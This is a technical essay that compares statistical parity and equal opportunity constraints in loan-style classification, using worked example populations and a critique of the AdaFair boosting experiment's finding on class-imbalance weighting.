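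*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a similar toolkit that searches over combinations of group thresholds instead of solving for λ. It can optimise any measure based on the counts of true and false positives and negatives, including every mixture of ordinary and balanced error. If group membership is unavailable at prediction time, a second classifier estimates it.

These tools handle the objective and the constraint together. This matters because a new τ in the formulas generally needs a new λ, so moving the thresholds without recalculating λ can reopen the selection-rate gap. Delaney and colleagues took classifiers that other methods had trained to satisfy statistical parity. When they adjusted the thresholds to improve balanced accuracy, the selection-rate gaps grew.

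Comparisons between classifiers can also confuse the effect of a constraint with the effect of a different objective. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares methods that kept their models' default thresholds with a threshold optimiser fitted to maximise balanced accuracy under equalized odds, which requires equal true-positive and true-negative rates across groups. The optimiser reduced accuracy in the worst-off group by 13.3 percentage points on average, but reduced balanced accuracy there by only 3.2 points. Much of the accuracy loss that appears to come from the constraint was therefore probably due to the change in objective.

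The data used to set the thresholds also matters. Delaney and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the Adult dataset using a Fairlearn method that applies the constraint during training. The equal-opportunity gap was zero on the training data and 8.8 percentage points on the test data. OxonFair, which sets thresholds on held-out data, had a test gap of 1.1 points at the same 81% accuracy. Thresholds set on held-out data are still estimates, and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification* proves that estimating them from a finite sample can add to the error.

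The same thresholds can also be built into the training data. Zeng and colleagues show that it is enough to multiply the number of positives in each group by 1 − θ_a and the number of negatives by θ_a, then train an ordinary classifier with a cut-off of 1/2. With the lender's thresholds for statistical parity, group A's class balance stays the same, while each positive in group B counts as much as nine negatives. A single set of weights accounts for both the error weighting and the fairness constraint.

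Changing c or the constraint this way requires retraining the model, whereas post-processing only requires new thresholds. But Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) point out in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* that post-processing often loses more accuracy than methods that apply the constraint during training. The group thresholds are optimal for the true class probabilities, which a trained model may estimate poorly.

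## Three worked populations in which the answer changes

The response to c depends on how many people join the selection as τ falls and on their class probabilities, so the answer can change with the population. The three populations below each have 10,000 applicants for the lender's line of credit. In population 1, balanced accuracy responds less under statistical parity than under equal opportunity, as Iosifidis and colleagues reported. Population 2 has 200 more high earners in one group, and the order reverses. In population 3 the scores are perfect, and equal opportunity does not respond.

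Each group has only two or three different class probabilities, so readers can check everything by hand. As before, the lender raises the common selection rate, or the common true-positive rate, as long as the share of high earners among the next people selected is above τ. If the best rate requires selecting only some of the people with the same class probability, the lender chooses among them at random, so the counts are averages and some are fractions.

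### Population 1: statistical parity responds less

| | Class probability | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorers | 0.8 | 500 | 100 |
| Middle scorers | 0.3 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Low scorers | 0.05 in A, 0.0065 in B | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| All applicants | | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| High earners | | 1,000 | 200 |

Only 30 of the 4,600 low scorers in group B are high earners. The overall base rate is 12%, so τ falls from 0.5 at c = 0 to 0.12 at c = 1.

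Without a constraint, the lender selects only the top scorers at c = 0. They include 400 of the 1,000 high earners in group A and 80 of the 200 in group B, which is 40% of each. At c = 1 the lender adds the middle scorers and selects 85% of the high earners in each group. The unconstrained classifier therefore already satisfies equal opportunity in both cases, so it is also the best classifier under that constraint.

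Statistical parity does need an adjustment, because the unconstrained selection rates are 10% and 2% at c = 0. The groups are the same size, so each increase in the common rate takes equal numbers from both:

| Common selection rate | Next people in group A | Next people in group B | High earners among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 2% | Top scorers | Top scorers | 80% |
| 2% to 8% | Top scorers | Middle scorers | 55% |
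| 8% to 10% | Top scorers | Low scorers | 40.3% |
| 10% to 40% | Middle scorers | Low scorers | 15.3% |
| 40% to 100% | Low scorers | Low scorers | 2.8% |

At c = 0 the lender stops at 8%, because fewer than half of the next people are high earners. At c = 1 the lender continues to 40%, because 15.3% is still above 12%.

| | Statistical parity, c = 0 | Statistical parity, c = 1 | Equal opportunity, c = 0 | Equal opportunity, c = 1 |
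|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 8% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Selection rate, group B | 8% | 40% | 2% | 8% |
| True-positive rate, group A | 32% | 85% | 40% | 85% |
| True-positive rate, group B | 85% | 90.2% | 40% | 85% |
| True-negative rate, overall | 96.5% | 66.3% | 98.6% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 68.6% | 91.6% | 84.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 68.7% | 76.1% | 69.3% | 84.7% |

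Balanced accuracy rises by 7.4 points under statistical parity and by 15.3 points under equal opportunity. The two constraints start from almost the same balanced accuracy, so nearly all of the difference arises at c = 1, where imposing statistical parity lowers balanced accuracy by 8.6 points.

Between c = 0 and c = 1, the lender selects 3,200 more people under statistical parity and only 1,800 more under equal opportunity, so statistical parity does not limit the number of selections. The 1,800 are all middle scorers, with a class probability of 0.3. Of the 3,200, the last 3,000 are half middle scorers from group A and half low scorers from group B, and their average class probability is 0.153. Selecting someone changes balanced accuracy in proportion to η − π, where η is the person's class probability and π is 0.12. Each of the 1,800 therefore adds more than five times as much to balanced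 accuracy as the average person among the 3,000.

The response formula gives the same result. As τ falls from 0.5 to 0.12, the average rise in the selection rate is 4.1 points under statistical parity, where most of the rise comes only after τ drops below 0.153, and 8.5 points under equal opportunity. Multiplying each average by 1.80 gives the corresponding response.

This delay makes statistical parity look even less responsive at intermediate values of c. Under equal opportunity, the lender adds the middle scorers once c reaches about 0.32, which produces the whole 15.3-point gain. Under statistical parity, the common rate rises from 8% to 10% at c ≈ 0.13 and stays there until c ≈ 0.81, so balanced accuracy over most of the range is 71.3%, only 2.7 points higher than at c = 0. Someone who tried only c = 0 and c = 0.8 would conclude that the weighting hardly matters under statistical parity.

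The final step also lowers ordinary accuracy to 68.6%, while predicting that nobody is a high earner would give 88%. To reach a selection rate of 40% in group B, the lender has to select 1,600 of that group's low scorers, and only about 10 of them are high earners.

Common rates this high also occur with real data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a classifier that came close to statistical parity by labelling roughly two in five borrowers in each quartile as defaulters.

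### Population 2: equal opportunity responds less

Population 2 is the same except that 230, instead of 30, of the 4,600 low scorers in group B are high earners. Low scorers in group B now have a class probability of 0.05, the same as those in group A. Group B has 400 high earners, the overall base rate is 14%, and τ falls from 0.5 to 0.14.

| | Statistical parity, c = 0 | Statistical parity, c = 1 | Equal opportunity, c = 0 | Equal opportunity, c = 1 |
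|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 8% | 40% | 10% | 11.7% |
| Selection rate, group B | 8% | 40% | 7.3% | 8% |
| True-positive rate, group A | 32% | 85% | 40% | 42.5% |
| True-positive rate, group B | 42.5% | 62.5% | 40% | 42.5% |
| True-negative rate, overall | 96.4% | 66.3% | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy | 87.8% | 68.0% | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.7% | 72.4% | 68.2% | 69.0% |

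Statistical parity now has the larger response, 6.7 points compared with 0.8 for equal opportunity. Its response is slightly smaller than in population 1, but the order reverses because the response under equal opportunity has almost disappeared.

Group B's top and middle scorers include 170 of its high earners, which is 42.5% of them, compared with 85% in population 1. To raise the common true-positive rate any further, the lender has to select from group B's low scorers, where it takes 20 selections on average to find one high earner.

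At that point, one more percentage point means finding 10 more high earners in group A, which takes about 33 selections among its middle scorers, and 4 more in group B, which takes 80 selections among its low scorers. That is 14 high earners in about 113 selections, or 12.4%, which is below the 14% needed at c = 1. If the lender went on to 85% anyway, it would have to select 3,400 low scorers from group B to find 170 high earners, and balanced accuracy would fall from 69.0% to 65.7%.

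Statistical parity also requires the lender to select low scorers from group B, but fewer of them. Each one-point rise in the common selection rate adds 50 people from each group. The 50 middle scorers from group A include 15 high earners, and the 50 low scorers from group B include 2.5. High earners are therefore 17.5% of the 100 people added, which is above 14%, so the lender keeps raising the selection rate to 40%. Under equal opportunity, about 70% of the next selections would come from group B, compared with half under statistical parity.

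The change from population 1 to population 2 is gradual. At c = 1, the best common true-positive rate is reached when group B runs out of middle scorers. This happens at 85% with 30 high earners among the low scorers, at about 62% with 106, and at 42.5% with 230. With 106, which is 2.3% of the low scorers, the two constraints have almost equal responses of about 7.1 points each. Which constraint responds more can therefore depend on differences among people whom the lender would regard as very unlikely to be high earners. A classifier that estimated these small probabilities badly could put the two constraints in the wrong order.

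Equal opportunity also raises balanced accuracy at c = 0 and lowers it at c = 1, and both effects reduce its response to the weighting. Without the constraint, balanced accuracy rises from 66.4% at c = 0 to 78.4% at c = 1. At c = 0, the unconstrained true-positive rates are 40% in group A and 20% in group B, and the lender closes the gap by adding middle scorers from group B. Selecting them improves balanced accuracy but not ordinary accuracy, so the constraint raises balanced accuracy by 1.8 points. At c = 1, the constraint keeps the lender from selecting most of group A's middle scorers, which lowers balanced accuracy by 9.4 points.

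The better constraint for balanced accuracy therefore depends on c in this population. Equal opportunity is ahead by 2.5 points at c = 0 and behind by 3.4 points at c = 1. Liu and colleagues similarly concluded that no general rule can rank the two constraints by their effect on the disadvantaged group's later credit scores. They found settings where statistical parity harms the group and equal opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse is true.

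### Population 3: only statistical parity responds

In population 3 the lender knows exactly who is a high earner, so every class probability is 0 or 1. Group A has 4,000 people, of whom 800 are high earners (a base rate of 20%). Group B has 6,000 people, of whom 300 are high earners (5%). The overall base rate is 11%.

Under equal opportunity the lender selects only the 1,100 high earners, whatever the value of c. Both true-positive rates are 100% and the false-positive rates are equal, so the classifier also satisfies equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that equalized odds never excludes a perfect classifier, even when base rates differ.

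Statistical parity does rule out selecting exactly the high earners here, because the selection rates would be 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Up to a common rate of 5%, everyone the lender selects is a high earner. Above 5%, group B has no high earners left, so only the 40% of further selections that come from group A are high earners. At c = 0, this share is below τ = 0.5, so the lender stops at 5%. At c = 1, it is well above τ = 0.11, so the lender continues to 20%, where group A also runs out of high earners.

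| | Statistical parity, c = 0 | Statistical parity, c = 1 | Equal opportunity, any c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate, group B | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| True-positive rate, group A | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| True-positive rate, group B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True-negative rate, overall | 100% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.7% | 94.9% | 100% |

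The response is 22.2 points under statistical parity and zero under equal opportunity. Statistical parity responds strongly because it causes a large loss at c = 0. Equal opportunity causes no loss here, so there is nothing to improve and the zero is not a weakness.

Under statistical parity, the whole change happens at c ≈ 0.12, where τ passes 0.4. A small amount of balanced error in the objective is therefore enough to produce it, whereas the largest step in population 1 needed c ≈ 0.81.

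Statistical parity makes some errors unavoidable, but the weighting determines which ones. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. If both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference between their base rates. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves this bound and shows that it cannot be improved in general.

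The difference in population 3 is 15 points, and the lender reaches the bound at both settings. At c = 0 it misses 600 high earners, all in group A, so the error rate is 15% in group A and zero in group B. At c = 1 it makes 900 false positives, all in group B, so the error rate is zero in group A and 15% in group B. Ordinary error is lower at c = 0, but balanced error is lower at c = 1 because it counts one missed high earner as much as about eight false positives.

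*From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) proves that, when scores are perfect and there are no ties, the best policy under statistical parity either accepts only some of the positives in the group that has more of them, or accepts every positive, plus some negatives from the other group. The choice depends only on the groups' shares of the population and on the payoffs from accepting a positive and a negative. If those payoffs are 1 − τ and −τ, the lender turns away some high earners in group A when that group's share of the population is below τ, and otherwise accepts extra people from group B.

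The response therefore depends on group size. If group A made up 60% of the population, its share would be above τ even at c = 0. The lender would select 20% of each group at every value of c, balanced accuracy would stay at 96.5%, and statistical parity would not respond either. With these base rates, statistical parity responds only when group A makes up between about 6% and 50% of the population.

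### How group size changes the number of selections

At c = 0 in population 1, the lender selects 600 people without a constraint, 500 from group A and 100 from group B, and 800 under statistical parity, 400 from each group. Iosifidis and colleagues suggest that statistical parity indirectly leads to more positive predictions, as it does here, but the increase depends on the relative sizes of the groups.

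When the common rate rises from 2% to 8%, the next people are top scorers in group A, with a class probability of 0.8, and middle scorers in group B, with 0.3. If group A's share of the population is p_A, the share of high earners among them is

0.8 × p_A + 0.3 × (1 − p_A) = 0.3 + 0.5 × p_A

This is above 1/2 only if p_A is above 40%. If group A is smaller than that, the lender stops at 2%, so the constraint lowers group A's selection rate from 10% to 2% and leaves group B's at 2%. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off, here without helping anyone in group B.

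Suppose group A makes up 35% of the 10,000 applicants, and each group keeps the same mix of scores:

| | Group A is 50% | Group A is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Selected at c = 0, no constraint | 600 | 480 |
| Selected at c = 0, statistical parity | 800 | 200 |
| Balanced accuracy, statistical parity, c = 0 | 68.7% | 58.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, statistical parity, c = 1 | 76.1% | 75.7% |
| Response under statistical parity | 7.4 points | 17.6 points |
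| Balanced accuracy, equal opportunity, c = 0 | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Balanced accuracy, equal opportunity, c = 1 | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Response under equal opportunity | 15.3 points | 16.9 points |

When group A is smaller, statistical parity at c = 0 makes fewer than half as many selections as no constraint. The order of the responses also reverses, even though the scores are as informative as before. At c = 1, the common selection rate is 40% for both group sizes, so balanced accuracy ends up almost the same, but it starts more than 10 points lower when group A is small. With these scores, statistical parity responds more than equal opportunity when group A makes up between about a third and 40% of the population.

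Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) prove in *Fairness May Backfire* that when a classifier may use group membership, the best way to satisfy either constraint never raises the better-off group's rate and never lowers the other group's. The better-off group is the one with the higher selection rate under statistical parity, or the higher true-positive rate under equal opportunity. The theorem gives the direction of each change but not its size, so the total number of selections can rise or fall. Both versions of population 1 fit the theorem. In one, group A's rate falls from 10% to 8% and group B's rises from 2% to 8%. In the other, group A's rate falls from 10% to 2% and group B's stays at 2%.

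*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds a similar effect of group size using a different method, weighting training examples by group and class. With logistic regression, this roughly halved the gap in selection rates, for example from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. It did so partly by lowering the selection rate of the group with the higher base rate, and lowered it significantly more when that group was a minority than when the groups were the same size. Because the method does not solve for the best classifier under statistical parity, this result supports the direction of the effect in population 1 but not its size.

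If the lender cannot use group membership, both groups can lose. Suppose the groups in population 1 are the same size again, and the lender sees only whether an applicant is a top, middle or low scorer. Selecting all 600 top scorers gives rates of 10% in group A and 2% in group B. Only low scorers are more common in group B, so the lender has to add some of them to close the gap. Adding a quarter of them, 750 from group A and 1,150 from group B, brings both rates to 25%.

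Those 2,500 people include 525 high earners, or 21%. At c = 0 this share is far below τ, so the lender does best by selecting nobody. Selection rates fall to zero, from 10% in group A and 2% in group B. Yang and colleagues explain such cases by what they call masked candidates, people whose features are more typical of the other group. The 100 top scorers in group B are masked because most top scorers belong to group A. A correction aimed at group A therefore excludes those 100 people too.

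At c = 1 the 21% is above τ = 0.12, so the lender selects all 2,500. It doesn't add the middle scorers, because that would require adding another three quarters of the low scorers, and only 9% of that batch would be high earners. Balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 60.7%. Equal opportunity still holds without adjustment, because selecting whole tiers captures the same share of each group's high earners, and the response under equal opportunity is still 15.3 points. Compared with no constraint, statistical parity lowers the number of selections from 600 to zero at c = 0 and raises it from 2,400 to 2,500 at c = 1.

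## The boosting experiment behind the finding, and its explanation

In the worked populations, the lender knew every class probability and could set any threshold. AdaFair, the boosting method that Iosifidis and colleagues tested, learns its scores from data and uses c only after training, to decide how many of its small classifiers to keep. The weak response under statistical parity could therefore come from the constraint itself, from how AdaFair trains, or from c affecting only the number of classifiers kept.

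### How AdaFair trains

AdaFair extends AdaBoost, a standard boosting algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a stronger one. The weak classifiers here are decision stumps, trees with a single split, such as whether someone worked more than 40 weeks in the year. Each stump votes positive or negative, with more weight given to more accurate stumps, and the ensemble predicts the class with the larger weighted total.

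All training examples start with the same weight. In each round, AdaBoost fits a stump to the weighted data and then gives more weight to the examples that the stump got wrong. If the stump's weighted error is e, its vote is

α = ½ × ln((1 − e) / e)

The weight of each misclassified example is then multiplied by exp(α) and the weight of every other example by exp(−α).

This already corrects some class imbalance. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the first stump predicts negative for everyone. Its error is 0.1, so exp(α) = 3. The positives' total weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the negatives' falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the second stump trains on balanced classes. But unless the second stump's weighted error is below 10%, the first has the larger vote and the two together still select nobody. A short sequence of stumps can therefore select far fewer people than a long one, whatever the value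 of c.

AdaFair adds a fairness step to each round. It measures the fairness gap of the ensemble so far and multiplies some of the weights by 1 + u, where u is the size of the gap. A gap of 9 percentage points gives a factor of 1.09. Under statistical parity, the extra weight goes to every member of the disadvantaged group that the latest stump misclassified, including false positives. Under equal opportunity, it goes only to that group's false negatives.

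The gap is cumulative because it depends on the whole ensemble so far. When Iosifidis and colleagues used only the latest stump's gap, the final statistical-parity gap was 31 points larger on Adult and 12 to 15 points larger on the other three datasets.

AdaFair's printed formulas for equal opportunity appear to contain a sign error. They define the gap as the unprotected group's false-negative rate minus the protected group's, but give the protected group extra weight when the gap is positive, which is when that group is better off. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so this is probably a misprint. An implementation based on the formulas alone would favour the wrong group.

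Extra weight does not guarantee fair predictions. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) makes this point about a related method that limits the difference in total weight between two groups' positives. This limit applies to the training data and does not bound any gap in the classifier's predictions. AdaFair addresses this by considering the fairness gap again when it chooses the final classifier.

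### What c can change

After the last round, AdaFair keeps only the first k stumps. It chooses k to minimise

c × balanced error + (1 − c) × ordinary error + fairness gap

on validation data, which it did not use to fit the stumps. The stumps and their votes are the same for every value of c, so raising c can only replace one starting portion of the sequence with another.

Some invented figures for a base rate of 10% show how the choice works:

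| Stumps kept | Ordinary error | Balanced error | Fairness gap | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 | 8% | 30% | 1 point | 9 | 31 |
| First 120 | 9% | 24% | 1 point | 10 | 25 |
| All 200 | 12% | 20% | 3 points | 15 | 23 |

AdaFair would keep 40 stumps at c = 0, switch to 120 at c ≈ 0.14 and keep all 200 from c ≈ 0.71, raising balanced accuracy by 10 points in total. If the full sequence had a fairness gap of 6 points instead of 3, its score at c = 1 would be 26, so AdaFair would stop at 120 stumps and gain only 6 points. A larger fairness gap can therefore shrink the response even if no error rate changes.

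The fairness gap is a penalty rather than a strict constraint, and one point of gap counts as much as one point of error. Balanced accuracy on the validation data can therefore be lower at c = 1 than at c = 0, but only if the gap is smaller by at least as much.

A response of zero means AdaFair chose the same number of stumps at both settings, or two different numbers with the same balanced error. Either could happen even if a better classifier that satisfied the constraint existed outside the sequence.

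### The experiment and its results

Iosifidis and colleagues compared men and women in Compas, Adult and KDD census, and married and single customers in Bank. For each dataset, they made 10 random splits into equal training and test halves and set aside a third of each training half for choosing k, which left only about 870 people in Compas. They trained 200 stumps and raised c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

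The results for statistical parity appear mainly in a figure. According to the text, balanced accuracy was lowest at c = 0 on all three imbalanced datasets and increased with c, but only slightly compared with the other criteria. The parity gap stayed close to zero throughout. The text includes neither the size of the increase in balanced accuracy nor a statistical test.

The paper does not name the dataset behind the 8% gain under equal opportunity, but it reports similar behaviour on all the imbalanced datasets. The gain is probably 8 percentage points, since the paper's other comparisons seem to be in percentage points. The gap again stayed close to zero, and c made little difference on Compas.

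There are more numbers for a third criterion, disparate mistreatment. This adds the absolute gaps in true-positive and true-negative rates, so it is zero when equalized odds holds. The changes from c = 0 to c = 1, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Implied change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +12 women, +11 men | −4 women, −5 men | +3 to +4 |
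| Bank | +16 both groups | −1 married, −2 single | +7 to +7.5 |
| KDD census | +27 both groups | −4 both groups | +11.5 |

The last column follows from the other two. The response grows with class imbalance, as the threshold analysis would lead us to expect.

An earlier version of the experiment showed a different pattern. *AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) used the same four datasets and the same criterion, under the name equalized odds. On Bank, the true-positive rates rose by 56 points instead of 16, which implies a gain of almost 24 points in balanced accuracy. On Adult they rose by 18 and 15 points, and on KDD census by 20. The 2019 algorithm also used each stump's confidence to set the weights, and the paper mentions no separate validation data for choosing k. Whatever caused the difference, the response on Bank was more than three times as large with the same data and fairness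 criterion. A small response under statistical parity could be just as sensitive to details of the algorithm.

The number of boosting rounds may also matter. In a separate 500-round run under disparate mistreatment, balanced error on Bank settled at about 22% only after more than 400 rounds. The main experiments stopped at 200 rounds, so the more balanced classifiers later in the sequence were not available at any value of c.

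### Does statistical parity lead to more positive predictions?

Iosifidis and colleagues attribute the weak response to statistical parity's requirement of equal positive prediction rates, which can indirectly force AdaFair to predict more positives. If so, the classifier at c = 0 already selects many of the people whom a higher c would add. Population 1 showed that this can happen, but also that statistical parity can reduce the number of selections when the better-off group is smaller. Comparing selection rates at c = 0 under the two constraints would test the explanation directly, but the paper's text does not include this comparison.

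The comparisons with other methods give some indirect support. On KDD census, AdaFair under statistical parity had a balanced accuracy 8.5 points higher than plain AdaBoost. According to the paper, AdaFair used c = 1 for the disparate-mistreatment comparisons, and presumably it did here too. If c hardly matters under statistical parity, most of this lead must already exist at c = 0 and so come from training.

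Another competitor, AdaBoost SDB, trains plain AdaBoost and then shifts its decision boundary to achieve statistical parity. AdaFair's balanced accuracy was 5 points higher on Adult and 10 points higher on both Bank and KDD census. By the same reasoning, AdaFair already has most of that lead at c = 0. Both methods aim for statistical parity, so that goal alone cannot explain the lead. The extra weights AdaFair uses during training are a more likely cause.

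But these weights also seem to help under disparate mistreatment. On KDD census, AdaFair was 17 points ahead of AdaBoost at c = 1 and gained 11.5 points between c = 0 and c = 1, so it must have been about 5.5 points ahead at c = 0. Iosifidis and colleagues note that under disparate mistreatment the fairness weights indirectly push the model to learn the positive class. Their explanation for statistical parity therefore requires the weights to help more under statistical parity than under disparate mistreatment. A lead of at most 8.5 points compared with 5.5, on one dataset, is weak evidence that they do.

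A related algorithm allows a cleaner test. Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, describe FABBOO, a boosting method for data that arrive one example at a time. FABBOO applies class weights during training and achieves statistical parity by adjusting the disadvantaged group's threshold. The experiments include a version without class weights and a basic booster with neither class weights nor a fairness adjustment. Their balanced accuracies were:

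| | Compas | Adult | Bank | KDD census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.2% | 73.9% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Statistical parity only | 64.3% | 74.1% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| Statistical parity and class weights | 64.3% | 76.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |

On the three imbalanced datasets, adding statistical parity alone raised the true-positive rate by 5 to 8 points. This agrees with the claim that statistical parity leads to more positive predictions, but the effect is partly built into FABBOO, which closes a gap by selecting more people from the disadvantaged group without changing the other group's threshold. Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on Adult, 3.4 on Bank and 1.9 on KDD census.

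Class weights added another 2.1, 13.9 and 12.4 points, while the parity gap stayed below half a point. These gains should have been small if the extra positive predictions from statistical parity made class balancing unnecessary. Across all nine datasets in the study, class weights raised average balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 71.1%.

FABBOO's class weights are also close to those in balanced error. FABBOO keeps a running estimate of the share of positives minus the share of negatives. It divides each positive's weight by one plus this difference, and each negative's weight by one minus it. At a base rate of 10%, the difference is −0.8, so positives get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and negatives 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56. These are the costs at c = 1 in the threshold derivation. The running estimate fluctuates, so the match is approximate, but the comparison comes close to changing c from 0 to 1 during training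 under statistical parity.

I take this as the best evidence against a general insensitivity to class weighting.

 The weak response that AdaFair showed probably depends on its use of c only after training, or on its way of imposing statistical parity.

A rerun of FABBOO by other researchers shows how the two constraints compare when both use class weights. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, ran it on 10 random orderings of Adult and of KDD census. The selection rates below follow from their balanced accuracies, true-positive rates and base rates:

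| | Adult, statistical parity | Adult, equal opportunity | KDD census, statistical parity | KDD census, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 73.5% | 70.5% | 71.5% | 69.3% |
| Selection rate | 33% | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.7% |

Statistical parity led to more positive predictions than equal opportunity on both datasets, but its balanced accuracy was lower because many of the additional selections were negatives. The same comparison without class weights would show whether statistical parity also selects more people at c = 0, where additional selections are more likely to help.

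### Where the extra weight goes

The fairness weights suggest two further explanations, both of which are inferences from the algorithm and not results that Iosifidis and colleagues report. One is that the statistical-parity gap persists in situations where the equal-opportunity gap disappears. Suppose a classifier has the same true-positive and true-negative rates in both groups. Its equal-opportunity gap is zero, so AdaFair adds no extra weight, even if it finds only a tenth of the positives. Its statistical-parity gap is

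(2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × (π_A − π_B)

This gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is no better than chance. On the Adult dataset, where the base rates of men and women differ by 19.5 points, the gap would be 3.9 points at a balanced accuracy of 60% and 11.7 points at 80%.

The small factor of 1.039 compounds across rounds. If the stumps misclassified a high-earning woman and a high-earning man in the same 50 rounds, and the gap was 3.9 points in each, her weight would grow to almost seven times his. Under equal opportunity, their weights would be equal.

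The same formula affects the choice of k. For a classifier of this kind on Adult, raising balanced accuracy by 10 points would widen the statistical-parity gap by 3.9 points, cancelling more than a third of the improvement in the score at c = 1. The equal-opportunity gap would not widen, so it would cancel none of the improvement. This can only be part of the explanation, since AdaFair found classifiers with almost no parity gap at every value of c.

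If persistence were the main cause, the response should be weakest where base rates differ most. In the FABBOO experiments, the basic booster had a parity gap of 17.8 points on Adult, 3.2 on Bank and 3.8 on KDD census. A numerical breakdown of AdaFair's response by dataset would therefore help test this explanation.

The other explanation is that statistical parity gives the extra weight to both missed positives and false positives in the disadvantaged group. When a classifier selects very few people, almost all its mistakes are missed positives. If the lender found only 5 of the 50 high earners in group B and made 2 false positives there, 45 of the 47 mistakes would be missed positives. Statistical parity would then push the next stump towards the positive class, much as equal opportunity does.

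The effect reverses as the classifier selects more people. If it found 85% of group B's high earners and correctly rejected 85% of the others, only about 5% of its mistakes in that group would be missed high earners. Most of the extra weight could then fall on false positives, which discourages selecting people from group B even though statistical parity requires selecting more of them. Such weights might raise balanced accuracy early in the sequence and limit it later, which would produce a weak response to c.

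However, any extra weight goes to the mistakes of the latest stump, not those of the ensemble. In the example above, the second stump trains on balanced classes while the ensemble still selects nobody. If that stump gets 20% of each class wrong, nine tenths of its mistakes are false positives. But each positive weighs nine times as much as each negative, so any extra weight in such a round would be split equally between false positives and missed positives. A low selection rate alone therefore does not show that the extra weight goes mainly to missed positives.

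### Does statistical parity limit balanced accuracy?

A weak response can also mean that there is little to gain at c = 1. Iosifidis and colleagues compare AdaFair with SMOTEBoost, which adds synthetic positives in every boosting round and has no fairness constraint. When AdaFair was constrained to statistical parity, SMOTEBoost had higher balanced accuracy on all three imbalanced datasets. When AdaFair was constrained to equal opportunity, SMOTEBoost was only half a point ahead on Adult, about level on Bank and 7 points behind on KDD census. They attribute SMOTEBoost's lead in the first comparison to AdaFair's statistical parity constraint, which shifts the decision boundary without regard to the true classes.

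Since SMOTEBoost does not depend on the constraint, it can serve as a common reference point. The difference in response between the two constraints has two parts:

response under equal opportunity − response under statistical parity = equal opportunity's lead at c = 1 + statistical parity's lead at c = 0

The explanation based on more positive predictions concerns the lead at c = 0, while a limit on balanced accuracy concerns the lead at c = 1. The table gives rough estimates of both in percentage points, assuming that the SMOTEBoost comparisons used c = 1 and that balanced accuracy did not change at all under statistical parity:

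| | Adult | Bank | KDD census |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTEBoost's lead over AdaFair, statistical parity | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| SMOTEBoost's lead over AdaFair, equal opportunity | 0.5 | about 0 | −7 |
| Equal opportunity's lead at c = 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Statistical parity's lead at c = 0, if equal opportunity gains 8 points | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| The same, if equal opportunity gains as much as disparate mistreatment | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

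On Bank and KDD census, most of the difference arises at c = 1 under either assumption. On Adult, that depends on how much balanced accuracy rises under equal opportunity. Any gain under statistical parity would reduce its estimated lead at c = 0 by the same amount. A lower result at c = 1 therefore seems to matter at least as much as the paper's explanation, although these figures combine rounded numbers from separate comparisons.

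Statistical parity itself may not cause the lower result. In the rerun by Lammers and colleagues, which used FABBOO, equal opportunity was ahead by 1.9 points on Adult, fairly close to the 3 points estimated for AdaFair. On KDD census it was ahead by only 0.4 points, compared with 9 for AdaFair. Lammers and colleagues suggest that statistical parity lowers the result more on Adult because the groups differ more there. If it lowers the result so little on KDD census with FABBOO, AdaFair's much larger difference there probably comes from its training weights or a lack of suitable classifiers in its sequence.

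SMOTEBoost is also an imperfect measure of the balanced accuracy achievable without a fairness constraint. On KDD census, AdaFair scored 7 points higher while satisfying equal opportunity, so SMOTEBoost was well below the best achievable. A better baseline would be AdaFair without its fairness weights or fairness penalty, with k chosen in the same way.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

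One set of training runs could provide most of the missing evidence. The records for each round would include each group's selection rate and error rates, the fairness gap, and the extra weight given to missed positives and to false positives. Since c does not affect training, the same records would cover every value of c.

| Possible explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity leads to more positive predictions | At c = 0, AdaFair selects more people under statistical parity than under equal opportunity or with no constraint |
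| The statistical-parity gap persists | Extra weight continues under statistical parity in rounds where it has almost stopped under equal opportunity |
| The extra weight favours missed positives | Missed positives receive most of it before the point where AdaFair stops at c = 0 |
| Statistical parity limits balanced accuracy | Even class-weighted training with separately fitted group thresholds has a low maximum under statistical parity |
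| AdaFair's sequence offers too little choice | That maximum is much higher than the best balanced accuracy in the sequence |

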